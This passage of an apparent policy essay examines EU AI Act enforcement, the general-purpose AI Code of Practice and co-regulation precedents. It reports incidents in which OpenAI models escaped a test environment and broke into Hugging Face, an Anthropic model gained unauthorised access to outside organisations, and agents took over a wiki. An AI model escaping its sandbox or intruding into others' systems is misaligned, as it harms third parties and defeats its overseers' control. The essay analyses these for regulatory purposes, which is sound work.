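California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on the second condition. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. However, California does not approve the frameworks either, and it leaves most of their content to the company, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising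 as little as possible. A vague framework offers less protection in the EU, because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the framework contains. The EU's maximum fine is also much larger, at €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

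These powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The request for information is at the bottom. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Higher up, the Commission can test the model itself, demand specific changes or have the model withdrawn.

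The unit responsible had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That number understates what it can do, because it can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. Even so, by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and other groups complained more specifically that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. Braithwaite's compliance groups were supposed to solve this problem, and the unit's small size makes it more serious.

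The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

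The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had either not published the compulsory summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. The Commission had already tried the bottom of the pyramid with them and was moving up. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. These channels give the office information that does not come from the provider.

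Signing the Code affects how the Commission uses its powers. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period is over, and it now checks mainly whether signatories follow the Code. The guidelines suggest that a provider that has not signed compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps, so Meta, which refused to sign, may have to do this. Commitments under the Code could also reduce a signatory's fine, but the Act does not specify by how much, and the maximum stays the same.

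### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most difficult case so far began before the Commission had these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Stan, two models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, a week after Hugging Face had reported the breach. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

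In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines serious incidents as those involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

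The intrusion does not clearly fit this list. Nobody died, and it is doubtful that Hugging Face is critical infrastructure or that the damage was irreversible. The better arguments for reporting it are that the agents seriously harmed property or, if they reached personal data, breached data protection law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code is clearer because it names cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline. OpenAI, a signatory, knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so its first report was due by 26 July at the latest.

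Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The date is unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline. Even if OpenAI was late, the Commission may be unable to fine it for a delay in July, because the Commission's power to impose fines began later.

Two other incidents at OpenAI show how much discretion a company has over what to report. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that this met the Act's definition, and suggests that a narrow reading would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's recent promises to disclose more. The Code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases, because it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un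 incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company.

Whether the Act applies to these escapes is also disputed. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies despite this exemption. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission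 compared such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason for the law to cover such cases, but it does not show that the law already covers them. The Commission has a stronger argument in the duty to assess systemic risks over a model's whole life. Under the Commission's guidelines, that life begins at the start of the main training run. PYMNTS describes the models as unreleased, while Stan identifies one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would be much harder to apply to it.

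The exemption matters more because the Code itself is not binding. Its security measures apply during development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to them. But breaking the Code is not an offence, so the Commission has to prove a breach of the Act.

According to The Next Web's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

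By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

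## Whether co-regulation is weak precaution or adaptive governance

A code of practice can be both weakly precautionary and adaptive, because the two terms describe different things. Precaution means acting against a serious threat before anyone has proof of harm, and its strength depends on how much protection people get while the evidence is incomplete. Adaptive governance means writing rules so that regulators can revise them as knowledge grows. A strict measure can also be adaptive, such as a ban that lawmakers must reconsider every year, and a measure can be neither strict nor adaptive, such as a vague pledge that nobody revisits.

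The Code is precautionary in form, since companies must look for dangers such as loss of control before any such disaster. Critics call it weak because they think a company can comply without making anyone much safer. Defenders reply that a flexible code can be improved, though this helps only if someone revises it.

### The Act is general, so the Code sets the level of protection

The drafting history supports this criticism, because the risks a signatory had to assess kept changing while the Act stayed the same. Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, follows the list of risks through four versions. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. The third draft kept the split and weakened the wording further. In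 CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, campaign groups objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights, and the risk of child sexual abuse material, had become voluntary. The final text dropped the split.

However, the Act did constrain the drafters. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that legislators had already settled which risks count, because the Act names public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The final Code came closer to that reading.

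The Act leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2023) criticised the draft Act for this in *Regulatory Markets*. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin make the same criticism of the Code, under which each provider decides which systemic risks it will accept. They call this "a dangerous sliding scale".

Competitors can also affect a company's risk limits. Some safety frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which allow a company to proceed with a more capable model because a rival has released a potentially unsafe one. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Even with those conditions, the least careful developer can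 influence everyone else's limits.

Meta and other companies complain that the Code goes further than the Act. It can do so and still be weak precaution, because it commits signatories to a lot of testing and documentation but sets no limit on risk. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests a compromise, in which the Commission would promise not to punish signatories for missing commitments that go beyond the law. Those commitments would then be about as hard to enforce as the voluntary pledges companies made to the White House.

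### The companies have the most influence over the Code

Muller, who took part in the drafting as an expert, and Teilhard De Chardin call the process industry-dominated and say the final decisions leaned heavily on existing corporate practice. Torchio and Goodger found significant concessions in the last few months, when the Commission also became less open with participants. The final version lost its protections for whistleblowers, for example. Companies had workshops with the drafters. They also had leverage that civil society groups lacked, because they could threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code is useless without signatories.

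But industry also lost some arguments. The final text dropped the risk ranking, which critics thought favoured corporate interests, and kept the requirement for outside evaluation. Torchio and Goodger call the result an acceptable compromise. Borrowing from corporate practice is also weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because in 2024 few people outside the companies had experience managing these risks.

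The companies had a lot of influence, but it is hard to show that they had the most. They did get what they would have wanted on the question that matters most for precaution, because each company sets its own limit.

### The regulator cannot check what companies report

The Future Society, CeSIA and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. One easy way to check these declarations would be to look at public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers report scores. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether these benchmarks cover the dangers listed in the Code. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the ability or tendency each one tested, after comparing its judgements with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

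On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The six benchmarks mostly tested general knowledge, reasoning and bias. Specialists have other tests for dangerous abilities, so these risks may still be measurable, but the result shows that the AI Office cannot measure them from published scores and needs access to the models.

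The Commission has had the power to demand that access since August 2026, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, so "cannot check" is too strong. But the office's safety unit is small, and the known enforcement steps so far are requests for information. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

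How much this matters depends on the penalty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €90 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing its model early. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If *p* is the chance that the Commission detects the breach and fines the company, the fine deters it only if

*p* × €600 million > €90 million, or *p* > 15%.

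At a 10% chance, the expected fine is €60 million, so the company still gains by skipping the tests. If the company expects only half the maximum fine, *p* has to exceed 30% to deter it. If the gain were above €600 million, no fine could deter it, even if detection were certain.

The Commission can also take a model off the market. If the company expected to lose €2 billion in European profits that way, on top of the full fine, a 3.5% chance of incurring both losses would be enough to justify testing (90 ÷ 2,600). The severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid therefore matter a great deal. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and the consciences of the people involved, all of which give the company more reason to test. It also leaves out the harm to the public, which could be far larger than any fine.

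### Companies know the most about their models

The case for adaptive governance starts from the same gap in knowledge. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road and argue that AI can take too many roads for a regulator to put guardrails on them all. Even if a law forbids developers to use race as a variable, for instance, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a dog's leash because it lets companies explore but requires them to keep monitoring their models after release and show their records to regulators or auditors.

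The approach has worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food safety plans. Regulators can measure emissions and count illnesses, but they can't count the catastrophes that an AI company's safety plan prevented, so they will struggle to tell whether a plan is good or just well written. Coglianese and Crum also warn that without continuing oversight companies may just "go through the motions".

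In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains why the knowledge gap is unusually wide in AI. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but AI developers keep their training methods secret, and academic researchers cannot afford to reproduce the largest models. Hadfield proposes a confidential government register in which developers would disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known dangers. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. The reports that signatories send to the AI Office already provide some of the information the register would collect.

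It makes sense for the company that knows the most about a model to help design the tests, but that knowledge is a poor reason to let it decide how much danger other people should accept.

### Fixed rules date quickly

The AI Act provides evidence for this. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin point out that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may miss powerful models as developers learn to do more with less computing power. The Act's exemption for testing before release also makes it doubtful whether the law covers agents that escape from a test.

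Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and argue for voluntary private standards over traditional regulation. They expect standards bodies to draw on better expertise and react faster than governments. They admit that industry can capture these bodies, but think it's unfair to compare them with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist.

The point about method is fair, but the long delay to the EU's standards for high-risk AI systems counts against the claim about speed.

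The need for flexibility is not a reason to reject a few firm limits, because some fixed rules remain useful as AI changes. A ban on releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would apply however the model was built. Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

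### A code is easy to revise

The Commission has not published a revised version of the Code in the nearly 17 months since it came out. Torchio and Goodger expect the next review by 2027.

The AI Office has instead adapted the Code by interpreting it. It has used the signatories' task force to explain its views on marginal-risk clauses and on how companies can study real-world use of a model to find risks that tests missed. The European Commission's checklist on responsibility for risk is another example. Interpretation is faster than redrafting, but it can only clarify existing commitments.

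Some critics wanted the Code to include new commitments. In September 2025, Torchio and Goodger recommended that companies send the AI Office interim reports before releasing a model, because a regulator that gets the full report at release may learn of a danger too late. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin complained that the Code did not address models that companies use only internally. Ten months after the first of these warnings, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Interim reports might not have prevented that, but the incident was a clear reason to reopen the text. Although the Code can be adapted, its commitments have not changed so far.

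### Licensed private regulators as an alternative

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets". Clark co-founded and helps run Anthropic, which the proposal would regulate. The government would first set an outcome, such as that an AI model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. To be licensed as regulators, private firms would have to show that their methods achieve this outcome. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The government would supervise the firms and revoke the licence of any that failed.

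This would fix the Code's main weakness because elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. Competition would also give private regulators a reason to invest in better tests. Hadfield compares these regulators with FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities dealers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA has no competitors, so the government could hardly close it. If there were several licensed regulators, the government could close one and let its clients move to another.

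One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that an overly lenient regulator risks losing its licence, and with it all its clients, and concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008 they too had official recognition and competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

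The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence also works only if the government can detect its failures in time. The government can count car crashes, but a regulator with poor tests for biological risks might look successful for years. Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, a private regulator might also depend on one or two clients.

### Nuclear plants: inspection by peers

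The American nuclear industry is the best precedent for companies checking one another. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

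Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90% in 2002. These improvements cannot all be attributed to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO and the federal regulator depended on each other. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the top executives left. But both INPO and the regulator missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

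INPO shows that outsiders can check complicated technical work if they have access and a strong regulator behind them. But most utilities had regional monopolies at the time, so they could share their safety methods freely. AI companies compete fiercely and guard theirs. They also have no common insurer that charges careless members more. The nearest American equivalent is the White House accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will have no regulator like the nuclear one behind them.

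### Banks: companies measuring their own risk

The Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The lower the estimate, the less capital a bank had to hold against losses. Supervisors had to approve the models first, a step the AI Office does not take with safety frameworks.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international bank capital rules, compared how banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Differences between their models could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, more so when they had more to gain.

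In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor for a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs. The total may not fall below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €50 billion. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank used to need €4 billion. With the floor it needs 8% of €72.5 billion, or €5.8 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and will reach the full 72.5% in 2030, 26 years after Basel II.

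This precedent is a bad sign for the Code. Supervisors could check banks' models against years of data on defaults, and banks still adjusted the numbers in their favor. AI companies have almost no comparable data on catastrophes. A floor also requires a standard method of measuring risk, and there is no agreed method for measuring systemic risk from AI. A first step would be a set of common tests that outsiders run and that no company may replace with its own.

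### Disinformation: a code that did change

The EU's code on disinformation shows that a code can develop. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign it in 2018, when it had no legal backing. The 2022 version had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective that July, which meant auditors would check how well large platforms kept their commitments.

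Although the Commission could improve the text of the code, companies decided how much of it to accept, and they withdrew as it became stronger. Twitter left altogether in May 2023. In early 2025, shortly before the conversion, other platforms dropped individual measures, and Google declined to add fact-checking to its search results and YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, calculated that the large platforms had cut the measures they supported by nearly a third.

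Twitter, since renamed X, was still subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data and for keeping a defective archive of advertisements. The code also covered both subjects.

Binding duties have backed the AI Code almost from the start, so a company has less to gain by leaving it than Twitter had in 2023. But signatories can still withdraw if the Code becomes stricter, and the Commission can no longer extend it to companies that haven't signed it.
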